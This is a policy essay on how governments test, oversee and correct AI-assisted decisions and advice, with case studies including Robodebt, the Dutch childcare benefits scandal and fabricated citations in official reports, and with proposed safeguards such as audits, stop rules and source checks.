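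A register does not directly reduce overreliance, since caseworkers have no reason to look at it. It could help indirectly if it included test results, because journalists and auditors could then ask why an agency kept using a tool whose errors its staff had missed.

### Testing whether officials rely too much

None of these governments explicitly requires an agency to measure how often its officials accept wrong answers from AI. Canada's questionnaire covers areas such as the algorithm, the data and consultation, but its published outline includes no test of officials' reliance on the system. In the EU, a public body only has to describe its human oversight. The American rules come closest, because they require staff training and assessment and tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, but an agency could comply without showing its staff a wrong answer.

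A benefits office could run such a test before it adopts a system. It takes 60 closed claims with known answers, each either eligible or not eligible, and asks 20 officials to decide them. Each official decides 30 claims alone and 30 with the AI's answer, and the office swaps the two sets for half of the officials. In each set, six of the AI's answers are wrong, and the office plants errors if there are not enough real ones. At 10 minutes per claim, the test takes 200 hours of staff time in total. Suppose these are the results:

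| | Decisions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 600 | 504 (84%) |
| With AI, AI right | 480 | 456 (95%) |
| With AI, AI wrong | 120 | 48 (40%) |

Officials accepted 72 of the AI's 120 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 60%. The AI seems to have made no difference to accuracy, since officials got 504 of 600 claims (84%) right with or without it. But the AI was wrong on 20% of the test claims. If it is wrong on only 10% of real ones, the expected accuracy with AI is 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 40% = 89.5%, clearly better than 84%. This estimate is probably a little optimistic, because people tend to check less when a system is nearly always right. It is also slightly below the 90% that the office would get by accepting every answer, so the office has reason to reconsider the purpose of its human review.

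To check whether the overreliance comes from uncertainty, the office can sort the claims in the same data by how well officials did on them without AI. If officials accepted 40% of the wrong answers on easy claims and 80% on hard ones, a reminder to be careful would probably achieve little. The office might instead give officials more information about hard claims, or withhold the AI's answer on those claims until officials have looked into them.

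Officials who know they are being tested, and have no one waiting to be served, will probably check more carefully than usual. With only 120 wrong answers, the true rate of overreliance could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 69%, or in a wider range if officials differ greatly from one another. Before it sees the figures, the office should also decide what result would lead it to reject the system, and it should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model. A cabinet cannot run this kind of test on its own decisions about lockdowns.

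Suppliers can make testing easier or harder, and their usage terms may also forbid an agency from using a model for certain purposes, such as some kinds of surveillance. These terms can restrain an agency where no law does, but they are in effect approval rules that no legislature has debated, and a company can rewrite them or make an exception for a valuable customer. Governments can also set conditions. Under its directive, Canada's government reserves the right to test proprietary systems and let outsiders audit them. If an agency cannot inspect a model, OMB tells it to query the model and observe the output, or to give the supplier test data and obtain the results. An agency that lets the supplier run the test has to trust the supplier's figures, and it still learns nothing about how its own staff use the model.

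### Comparing AI with existing decisions

An AI system's error rate should be compared with that of officials. In the test above, the system was wrong on about 10% of claims and officials on about 16%, so an office that rejected the system for being imperfect would make 5.5 more mistakes in every 100 claims. The American rules reflect this argument by requiring the impact assessment to compare the AI's benefits with existing agency processes and consider the effects of not using AI. Green also accepts part of this argument, citing evidence that algorithms can make predictions relevant to policy more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants.

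Comparing an AI system with existing practice is fair only if the agency knows its own error rate, and many agencies have never measured it. An assessment that compares the AI's measured accuracy with a vague impression of staff accuracy can favour either the AI or the staff. The agency should also compare staff who use the AI with staff who don't, because the AI's accuracy on its own is relevant only if it will make decisions without staff.

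An AI system and a group of officials can also have the same error rate but cause very different harms. The system repeats the same mistake in every office, while officials make different mistakes and a claimant who appeals may get a more careful official. Andrews describes Australia's automated debt scheme, known as Robodebt, which made errors on a scale that no individual official could have. The government later agreed to refund or cancel 470,000 wrongly imposed debts.

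Green notes that an agency can reject an algorithm and still change its existing practice. If the money for the system would instead pay for simpler forms and enough staff to raise unaided accuracy from 84% to 91%, the office would do better to spend it that way.

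## Safeguards for policy advice, forecasts and chatbots

Most of the legal safeguards described so far protect people whose individual cases an agency is deciding. For example, a claimant who is refused benefits because of an AI score can often ask a human to review the decision. Usually no rule on AI applies when a minister closes every school in the country because of an AI forecast, or when a policy officer asks a chatbot to draft policy advice.

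### What the main rules leave out

Five of the main rules apply to those two situations as follows:

| Rule | What triggers it | Minister's forecast | Officer's chatbot draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with serious effects on an individual | No | No |
| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act | A significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement | No | No |
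| Canada's directive | A system that makes or supports a decision about a client | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | A listed use, such as welfare or asylum decisions | Usually no | Usually no |
| US memo M-25-21, high-impact rules | Output that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Possibly | Rarely |

The American rules come closest to covering forecasts, because a forecast could be the principal basis for a public health order. But a department can usually describe the forecast as one input among several, which would put it outside the rules. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Most government papers would therefore be exempt, and the duty does not cover confidential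 advice.

AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* found that public registers in Germany, Switzerland and Britain name many AI tools but give only a limited picture of how they influence decisions. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

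One reason to treat policy differently from individual cases is that a decision such as closing schools affects millions of people, so there is no single claimant to notify. Another is that ministers answer to parliament and voters. Older laws also still apply, whatever tools officials use.

### False evidence in official documents

An American court applied such law in August 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had told organisations that receive grants to prevent teenage pregnancy to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how the body works. Its funding notices cited seven studies in support. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs found that two of the studies did not exist and that the notices credited three others to journals that had never published them. The real articles that HHS might have meant did not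 support its claims.

The judge called nonexistent citations a hallmark of AI, though nobody has established that HHS used it. The U.S. District Court (2026) found the new policy "likely arbitrary and capricious", and Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) largely stopped HHS from implementing it until a final ruling. The court also objected to requirements that HHS had not explained, so it might have blocked the policy even if every citation had been real.

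A year earlier, the White House had published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The news outlet NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies it cited did not exist. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced all seven within hours, five of them with completely different references. *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*, a news article in the medical journal *BMJ*, adds that officials removed a tag from many citations. ChatGPT is known to leave this tag in text that people copy from it. The White House had not confirmed using AI when KFF Health News published *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected* (2025). If officials can replace five sources within hours without changing the report's conclusions, those conclusions probably did not depend much on the sources.

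Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system behind penalties for jobseekers, and approved an AI tool for analysing the system's code. Deloitte confirmed in a letter released by the Department of Finance that its staff also used generative AI to format citations and shorten a summary of a court case. The report cited books that do not exist and, according to Fortune (2025), included an invented quotation from a judgment.

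An academic noticed the errors, and a journalist asked about them in August 2025. In its letter, Deloitte said its staff had been trained to use AI responsibly and had reviewed the output, but had missed some mistakes. In an apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) acknowledged that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587. CFO Dive puts the whole contract at about A$440,000. The department published a corrected report in October 2025 and, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), corrected it again in February 2026. The AI tool had been approved for one task, but this did not prevent its use for another.

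The British case affected the public more directly. In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham decided to bar supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, largely because of violence at an earlier match in Amsterdam. Andy Cooke's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) listed eight inaccuracies in the force's written report. One was a reference to a match against West Ham United that never took place. An interviewee traced this error to a search with Microsoft's Copilot.

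A person seems to have made at least one of the other errors. The report said 5,000 officers were deployed in Amsterdam, but the force's own records showed about 2,000, and the Dutch police told inspectors the number was 1,200. The Dutch police said they had mentioned 5,000 when discussing a different match, in Paris.

The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because the advisory group decided on 16 October and discussed the written report on the 24th. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that a police letter of 10 October already contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. Some of this material never went through the force's intelligence unit, which should have validated it. The committee also criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards.

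Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force, and that the force had argued its case in a way that left the group little choice but to see a ban as the only viable course. This resembles the loss of options that Tretter fears from AI, except that insistent senior officers caused it. In August 2026 the police watchdog announced that it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member (IOPC, 2026). It has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

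In all these cases, outsiders exposed the errors after officials had used or published the documents. Invented books and football matches are among the easiest errors to find because anyone can look them up. A slanted summary or a poor forecast can't be caught that way, so the known incidents probably give a misleading picture of what goes wrong.

These cases are also weak evidence that uncertainty causes overreliance on AI. The police and HHS seem to have had a preferred answer but lacked evidence for it, while Deloitte's staff wanted tidy footnotes. In such cases, checking the sources would help more than a warning that the AI might be wrong.

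### Tools that nobody approved

West Midlands Police staff used Copilot while the force was still considering whether to authorise it, according to the debate on Parallel Parliament (2026). The chief constable twice told MPs that the force had not used AI for the false match, because nobody had told him otherwise. The staff's use of Copilot is an example of shadow AI, the use of AI tools without an organisation's knowledge or approval.

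Reliable figures on shadow AI in government are scarce. One person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues described an increase of "significantly over a thousand users a month" in council traffic to ChatGPT. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 80% of workers used unapproved tools, but that survey covered workers in general and came from a company that sells security software.

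Governments have responded with guidance and approved tools. Lyu and colleagues describe British guidance that urged civil servants never to put sensitive or personal data into public chatbots, followed by a 2025 playbook with ten principles. In the United States, OMB's memo M-25-21 tells agencies to write their own policies on generative AI. AlgorithmWatch reports that Britain's Ministry of Justice has arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use a business version of ChatGPT. Salahuddin and colleagues compared five widely used frameworks for managing cybersecurity and AI, and found that none covered shadow AI in enough detail for public bodies.

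The rules on sensitive data are sensible, but they do little to improve the quality of advice. Copilot could have invented the same match even if the force had approved it. West Midlands Police later blocked the tool, but more than 20 other forces kept using it, according to GB News' *Police STILL working with AI tool used to support Maccabi fan ban*. A ban can push staff towards their own phones, where nobody can see what they asked. It is probably safer to give them an approved tool that keeps records and require them to say when they use it.

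### A range instead of a single figure

Governments had ways of handling uncertain advice long before chatbots. The economist Charles Manski criticises the habit of presenting exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions, which he calls "incredible certitude". One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office's estimate that the 2010 health reform would reduce the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave no range, although a former director argued that the law would increase the deficit by $562 billion.

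Manski proposes starting with assumptions that nearly everyone accepts, reporting the range of results they allow, and then showing how each stronger assumption narrows that range. Suppose that 1,000 unemployed people complete a training scheme, and that 700 of them reply to a survey a year later, of whom 420 have a job. A chatbot summarising the survey might report that 60% of trainees found work, which is correct only if 60% of the 300 who did not reply also found work.

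| Assumption about the 300 who did not reply | Share of all trainees in work |
|---|---|
| None | 42% to 72% |
| They did no better than those who replied | 42% to 60% |
| They did exactly as well | 60% |

If half the trainees would have found work without the scheme, the single figure makes the scheme look like a success, but the first two rows don't settle whether it was. The ministry could try to trace the people who did not reply. If it finds 200 of them and 100 are in work, the range with no assumptions narrows to between 52% and 62%. Whatever happened to the rest, more trainees are then in work than the 50% who would have been without the scheme.

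The usual objection to giving a range is that ministers want one number. Manski repeats a story in which President Lyndon Johnson told an economist that ranges were for cattle. A range can also be too wide to help, though a wide range sometimes accurately reflects what is known.

Language models complicate the method because a chatbot can produce a plausible range as easily as a plausible number. The range is useful only if someone can trace each end to a stated assumption, as in the table. A system's confidence score cannot replace this check, because good calibration on past questions does not justify the assumptions behind a new one. It is also unclear whether ministers make better decisions when they see such ranges, since the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues tested public trust rather than decisions.

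### Named responsibility and fixed words

Britain's Aqua Book, which the Treasury first issued in 2015, is guidance on the quality of government analysis. It followed a review of government models after the Department for Transport cancelled the award of a major rail franchise in 2012, partly because of mistakes in its calculations. The book sets out separate roles for the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst who does it, and an assurer who checks that it is fit for purpose. Under the guidance, analysts should explain the uncertainty in their results, and the amount of checking should be in proportion to what is at stake.

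Under the Aqua Book, a named official would have to explain why an AI model is suitable for forecasting hospital admissions, and someone else would have to test that explanation. This would stop an office from treating the supplier's software as nobody's responsibility. But the Aqua Book is guidance rather than law, and a policy officer may not think of a chatbot's summary as analysis covered by it. The Australian case also shows that a formal review can miss references to invented books. Naming an assurer helps only if that person is independent of the analyst and has time to check the sources.

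Intelligence agencies have concentrated on wording. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The American intelligence standard now gives each phrase a fixed range:

| Phrase | Probability |
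|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The standard also separates probability from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence behind a judgement is. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. She might also give a new virus a 50% chance of spreading by summer, but with low confidence, because she has seen only a few reports. A minister should treat the two figures differently, since the virus estimate could change completely within a week.

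Fixed words for probability work less well when readers do not have the table in front of them. David Budescu and colleagues found that people reading similar phrases in climate change reports tended to take them as less extreme than intended, and understood them better when the numbers appeared in the same sentence. A briefing should therefore give the range beside the word, as in "likely (55–80%)". An office can instruct a chatbot to do the same, but this only standardises the vocabulary. If the model has no good basis for its estimate, the format makes a guess look official.

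To counter confirmation bias, the problem Cooke found in Birmingham, analysts can also list competing explanations and look for evidence against each. In 2019, Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use this technique or not. Those assigned to use it did not follow all its steps, and the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed. This result is a reason to test other safeguards before making them compulsory.

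### Options that hold up in several futures

Ranges and careful wording describe uncertainty, but a minister still has to decide what to do. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision-making for cases of deep uncertainty. Analysts using it look for an option that does tolerably well across many possible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. They run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails badly, and then try to improve it.

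One way to compare options is by regret, the difference between an option's cost and the cost of the best option in the same scenario. Suppose that a government is planning hospital capacity for the winter. Option A relies on existing wards, and option B also leases spare beds. The AI's main scenario is an ordinary winter, and another scenario has a more infectious variant. Costs are in millions:

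| | Cost in main scenario | Cost with variant | Regret in main scenario | Regret with variant | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Option B | 14 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A minister who looks only at the main forecast chooses A and expects to save 4 million, but one who wants the smallest maximum regret chooses B, because she can lose at most 4 million with B and 40 million with A.

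B has the smaller maximum regret as long as A would cost more than 24 million with the variant, so the figure of 60 does not have to be accurate. The minister also does not need to know how likely the variant is, which helps when experts cannot agree on a probability.

If she does have a credible probability, ignoring it can be a mistake. If *q* is the chance of the variant, the expected cost in millions is 10 + 50*q* for A and 14 + 6*q* for B, so B is cheaper on average only when *q* is above 4/44, or about 9%. At 2%, A would cost 11 million on average and B about 14.1 million, so the government would be paying about 3.1 million for the insurance B provides. It might still want that insurance if A's cost of 60 million with the variant would bankrupt the hospitals.

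The result also depends on who chooses the scenarios. An adviser who prefers A can leave out the variant, or add a scenario in which the company leasing the beds collapses, so that B costs 60 million and A only 10. B's maximum regret is then 50 million, and the rule picks A. The rule gives this scenario as much weight as any other, so somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Robust decision-making makes this choice more visible by testing many scenarios and showing which ones change the answer, but it still requires judgement.

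RAND has used the method with water agencies in the American West, among others, to find out under what conditions their long-term plans would fail. These case studies show that agencies can use the method and sometimes revise their plans as a result. It is hard to tell whether the revised plans turn out better, because only one of the possible futures happens.

### Adapting these methods to AI

AI makes it easier to run thousands of scenarios, but a single system that produces the main forecast and all the alternatives may omit the same factor from every one. An office can therefore ask for forecasts from rival models. In a 2022 study, Estee Cramer and colleagues compared forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in the United States and found that a combination of many models was more consistently accurate than any single model. Errors still grew as forecasts looked further ahead, and were three to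 five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week.

Those forecasts came from separate research teams, but two chatbots may have learned from much of the same text, so disagreement between them is more informative than agreement. If one model forecasts 9,000 hospital admissions and another 4,000, the minister's advisers should find out which assumption accounts for the difference before anyone averages the figures.

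Chatbots need an additional safeguard because their answers can depend on how an official phrases the question. AlgorithmWatch tested prompts that officials might write, such as a request for a briefing addressed to a named politician. In one example, replacing a politician from Germany's centre-left party with one from the centre-right reversed the model's answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. The tests were small and the effect did not always appear, but some official guidance advises staff to include this sort of context.

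An office that keeps a log of prompts, answers and model versions can repeat a question with the politician's name removed and see whether the conclusion changes. A log would also have let the chief constable find out how the false match entered the report. The log might not be public. The British government released seven of one minister's ChatGPT prompts after a request from *New Scientist*, but rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Officials who expect publication may move their candid questions to a private account. To reduce that risk, a government could give auditors full access and publish only the prompts behind published advice.

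Source checks are the simplest of these safeguards. Somebody first confirms that each source exists, then reads the passages that support the recommendation, because a document can cite a real article but misstate its contents, as in the HHS notices. Checking every citation is better than checking a sample. If five of a report's 40 citations are false, a random check of five will miss all the false ones about half the time. Confirming that all 40 exist might take 40 minutes, at one minute each.

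A rule requiring an alternative would make officials give the minister at least one other serious option, with the best evidence for it and the conditions in which it would work better than the recommended one. In Birmingham, the alternative could have been to admit the away fans but keep them separate from other people, as police forces sometimes do at high-risk matches. Officials can evade the rule by offering an option that nobody would choose. The second case may also add little except an appearance of balance if officials ask the same chatbot to write both.

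No published trial appears to have tested the log, the source check and the required alternative together on officials who use AI to advise ministers. A department could run one by giving 60 policy officers the same invented problem and an AI briefing with one false source and one missing option, and asking a random half to use all three safeguards. The trial would show whether those officers found more of the flaws and how much longer they took, but not whether a government would then choose better policies.

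## Gradual introduction, appeals and the power to reverse

Tests, reviewers and source checks will all miss some wrong advice. An agency can limit the harm by introducing AI slowly, continuing to look for errors after decisions take effect, and keeping the ability to stop the system and undo the damage. These measures can reduce how many people a mistake affects and how long it lasts, but they don't make officials less likely to accept wrong advice.

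### Starting with routine decisions

In *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts*, Tretter suggests introducing AI first for highly structured, repetitive decisions, such as budgeting and distributing money, and in regional rather than national politics. Governments would evaluate and refine the system there, and extend it to other decisions only if it proved reliable. Tretter expects this to expose the system's limits early and to help politicians and the public accept it.

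A town could start by having AI forecast how much salt its roads will need each winter. By spring it would know whether the forecast was good, and a mistake would waste some salt. Over several good winters, the town would also learn something about how its staff work, such as whether they keep the forecasts and report errors. Those habits would be useful in a crisis.

A record of accuracy is evidence only about the conditions in which the system was tested. If a system has predicted demand for hospital beds to within 5% for 100 ordinary weeks, that record is very little evidence of how well it would forecast an epidemic caused by a new virus. The record could even do harm, because people tend to check a system less when it has nearly always been right. A government could test the system on past epidemics, but a model trained on accounts of them may reproduce the recorded outcomes instead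 of forecasting them.

Routine decisions are not always low-risk either. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, both described below, involved repetitive decisions about distributing money, the kind Tretter would begin with. His advice to start locally would have helped more, since both operated nationwide. It may be better to begin where the agency can most easily find and correct errors. Xavier similarly proposes classifying each use of AI partly by whether its errors are reversible.

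### From trial to expiry date

A benefits office could begin with a trial in which the AI assesses real claims but officials do not see its answers. If the answers are good enough, officials in one district could start using them, and the office could compare their decisions with those of a similar district that does not use the AI. This second stage shows how officials use the system when people are waiting, which a test on closed files cannot show.

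Once the system is in general use, the office needs a monthly audit in which experienced staff decide 300 randomly chosen claims again without seeing the AI's answers. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An audit that finds none therefore lets the office be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. When no errors are found, dividing 3 by the number of decisions checked gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

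An error rate of 1% would still mean 50 wrong decisions a month. The result applies only to that month and that type of claim. If 15 of the 300 claimants had irregular earnings, finding no errors among them would show only that the error rate for such people is probably below about 18%. An audit also misses any mistake that the auditors make too.

A stop rule specifies in advance which result will suspend the system. For example, the office might suspend it whenever a monthly audit finds eight or more errors. A system with a true error rate of 1% would trigger this rule by chance in about 1% of months, while one with an error rate of 4% would trigger it in about nine months out of ten. Xavier proposes making such triggers automatic, which makes sense because a manager with a savings target has a reason to wait for another month of data. The office must also keep enough trained staff to decide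 claims without the AI, or suspending the system will leave claims undecided.

Appeals can reveal errors that the audit misses, since claimants know things that are not in their files. When an appeal or audit uncovers a mistake, fixing it means finding everyone else it affected and correcting their cases too, whether or not they complained. This requires good records. Andrews points out that many government systems do not record the rules and data behind each output, so staff have to reconstruct them when somebody challenges a decision.

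The last step is an expiry date, after which the office may not use the system unless someone renews its approval. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 applied this idea to emergency powers. Most of its temporary provisions lapsed after two years, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. An expiry date puts the burden of justifying the system on those who want to keep it, but renewal can become a formality. Publishing the audit results beforehand makes a real decision more likely.

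### Errors an agency never sees

An agency usually learns more about its wrong payments than its wrong refusals. It can check the people it pays, but someone it refuses may never contact it again. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is a known result that a system can learn from, and the agency's decisions determine which results anyone observes.

Suppose an office refuses 200 claims on an AI system's advice, and 60 of those claimants were eligible. If 15 of the 60 appeal and 12 win, the office's records will show that 6% of the refusals were wrong, when the true figure is 30%. If the supplier then retrains the system on these records, the other 48 wrong refusals will count as correct, and the system may learn to refuse similar people.

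The office can reduce this problem by auditing refusals separately and asking the claimants for evidence missing from their files. It could also pay a small random sample of borderline claimants it would otherwise refuse, then investigate whether they were eligible. Random approval is much harder to justify when a wrong decision could endanger others. A court that detains a defendant never learns whether he would have committed a crime if released, but it can hardly release people at random to find out. Researchers instead compare the outcomes of similar cases assigned to strict and lenient judges, which gives a less certain answer.

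### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in July 2015 and looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the scheme used annual figures from the tax office. The Department of Human Services spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights and treated any difference from what the person had reported as a possible debt.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost her job and received benefits until June, truthfully reporting no income. Her earnings average A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden income while she was unemployed. She would have to find old payslips to show that she hadn't.

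Officials had reason to expect this before the scheme began. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) reports that in 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that such debts might not be lawful. That same year, Human Services found that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from those it calculated manually. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging.

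A trial is of little use if nobody has to act on its results. The department did run a trial, with 2,600 people, and about 60% of them did not respond when it tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed. A draft brief on the results never reached the head of the department, and the scheme started on schedule.

Later warnings also failed. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the scheme, raised concerns with her managers in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry that year. Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, then supplied it with the false explanation that Human Services had changed its process. In his report, he relied on an assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme.

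People could win their appeals without changing how anyone else was treated. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. Human Services' lawyers found no grounds to appeal, but the department went on averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and The Canberra Times explains that an appeal by either department would have made the rulings public. The Royal Commission concluded that "individual recourse to review could make no impression" on a failure of this size.

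From 2017 the department required a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging, but this did not solve the problem either, because the calculation remained unlawful.

In 2019 two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court, and the government tried to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful. The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, gave his opinion on the scheme that September. In November the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income, about five years after the first legal warning and 32 months after Carney's ruling.

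By then the department had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), which also quotes a minister's figure of 433,000 victims. The government had expected to save A$4.77 billion, but the Royal Commission estimated the scheme cost it a net A$565 million before the latest compensation. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence, and the Commission was confident these were not the only such deaths.

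Compensating victims took even longer than stopping the scheme. They received about A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned people that they would lose their claim unless they registered by 6 March 2026. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered, so the average payment is A$3,800. Those who registered were fewer than a third of the 433,000 victims cited by the minister, though some of the others may not have been eligible.

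### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare and reclaims it from those not entitled to it. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes how the tax authority turned small mistakes into large debts. In 2009 the government's own lawyer advised that the authority could reduce an allowance when parents had not paid their share of the costs. The authority chose to cancel the whole allowance in such cases, which he had considered no more than "arguable".

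Under this "all or nothing" policy, a missing signature could cost parents a whole year's allowance. A family that had received €12,000 and failed to pay €300 of its own share might have to repay the full €12,000, even though the money had already gone to the childcare provider. The poorest parents received the largest allowances, so they faced the largest debts.

The policy became harsher in 2013, after a Bulgarian gang had defrauded other Dutch benefit schemes. The tax authority stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare provider, without first investigating each parent. It received an extra €25 million for checks but had to recoup this every year by cutting incorrectly awarded benefits, which gave it a financial reason to find errors.

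Between 2012 and 2019 officials judged 25,000 to 35,000 people to have acted with malice or gross negligence. These people could not get a repayment plan suited to their income and had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments. Those who failed to do so could lose their car or home. In 2020 a random check found that 94% of these judgements were unjustified by 2020 standards, in some cases because officials had not properly recorded their reasons. A similar check in 2013 might have spared many of these families.

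Officials at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a severe penalty for parents who did not know the rules. In March 2017 an adviser inside the tax authority recommended compensating one group of parents, and the authority's managers refused. The National Ombudsman made the same recommendation that August. Ministers treated that group as an isolated case until 2019.

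Appeals in the Netherlands failed for a different reason than in Australia. Parents often lost because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the "all or nothing" policy until 23 October 2019. The tax authority took the court's rulings as confirmation that it was right. An audit that checked only whether officials applied the policy correctly could have failed in the same way, because it would have passed many of the decisions that ruined families. Somebody also has to check whether the rule itself is lawful and fair.

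Reuters (2021) reported that around 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021, and DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that families were promised at least €30,000 each. Three years later, many parents were still waiting for redress and one couple was still fighting to get their children back from foster care, according to *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

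Efforts to repair harm can also compensate people who are not entitled to it. NL Times (2026) reported on a newspaper investigation that found some 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The government had decided to believe parents who said they had never received a letter, because it assumed its own records were incomplete. The ministry replied that it could not determine the number without reassessing every file. If the figure is right and each parent received only the minimum, the cost was €600 million. But checking every family first would have further delayed compensation for people who had already waited years.

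### What was AI and what was policy

People often describe both scandals as failures of AI, but AI had a small part in one and none in the other.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| AI | None | A self-learning model that selected applications for extra checks |
| Simple automation | Matching tax and benefit records, averaging income, sending letters | Processing payments and recoveries in bulk |
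| Policy and human decisions | Treating an average as proof of debt and leaving people to disprove it | Reclaiming a year's allowance for one error, stopping payments to whole groups, refusing repayment plans |

The Dutch model itself caused harm. The data protection authority found that the model used nationality improperly and discriminatorily from at least March 2016 to October 2018. But the model only selected applications for staff to check manually, and the policy determined the consequences of an error for the parents.

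Neither case is therefore strong evidence on whether uncertainty makes officials rely too much on AI. Many officials in Australia had been told that the method was wrong. The cases are better evidence on correcting errors, because the same obstacles would exist if a language model had produced the debts. Correction might even be harder, since a claimant can check an average with a calculator but cannot redo the work of a model that has learned from millions of records.

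### Rights to notice, explanation and appeal

To challenge a decision, a person needs to know that a system was involved and roughly why it produced its result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court clarified what counts as an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The company that ran the check cited trade secrecy and would not fully explain the rating.

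The court held that people subject to an automated decision under the GDPR can demand an explanation they can understand of which personal data the system used and how. It may be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. Handing over a complex formula does not meet the requirement. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the person's interests against the company's. A country may not give such information a blanket exemption from disclosure.

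Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, since the decision need not be fully automated. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation bases on the output of most of the AI systems the Act lists as high-risk. Anyone who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right will probably have little practical effect before 2 December 2027, when the Act's main rules for those systems are due to apply.

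The usual objection is that these rights leave the person harmed to get the error corrected. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 100 people. If 80 of them read the letter, half of those realise the decision is wrong, half of those appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, the agency corrects 16 errors and leaves 84. A better explanation might help more people realise the decision is wrong, but it does not give a sick or frightened person the energy to appeal. In the Robodebt trial, most people did not respond to the department.

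This is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but appeals are still worth having. They can bring out facts that no audit would find, and Carney's ruling identified the central legal flaw in Robodebt more than two years before the government accepted it. The lesson from Australia is that an agency should have to either appeal against a ruling or apply it to everyone in the same position. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that the benefits agency generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it. Otherwise, a person may run out of money before she wins.

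### Reforms in force by December 2026

The Netherlands ended the "all or nothing" policy on 25 December 2019 and now reclaims childcare allowance in proportion to the error. In 2020 it added a hardship clause, which the government had rejected when it designed the benefits system. The clause lets officials depart from the rules when applying them would be unreasonably harsh.

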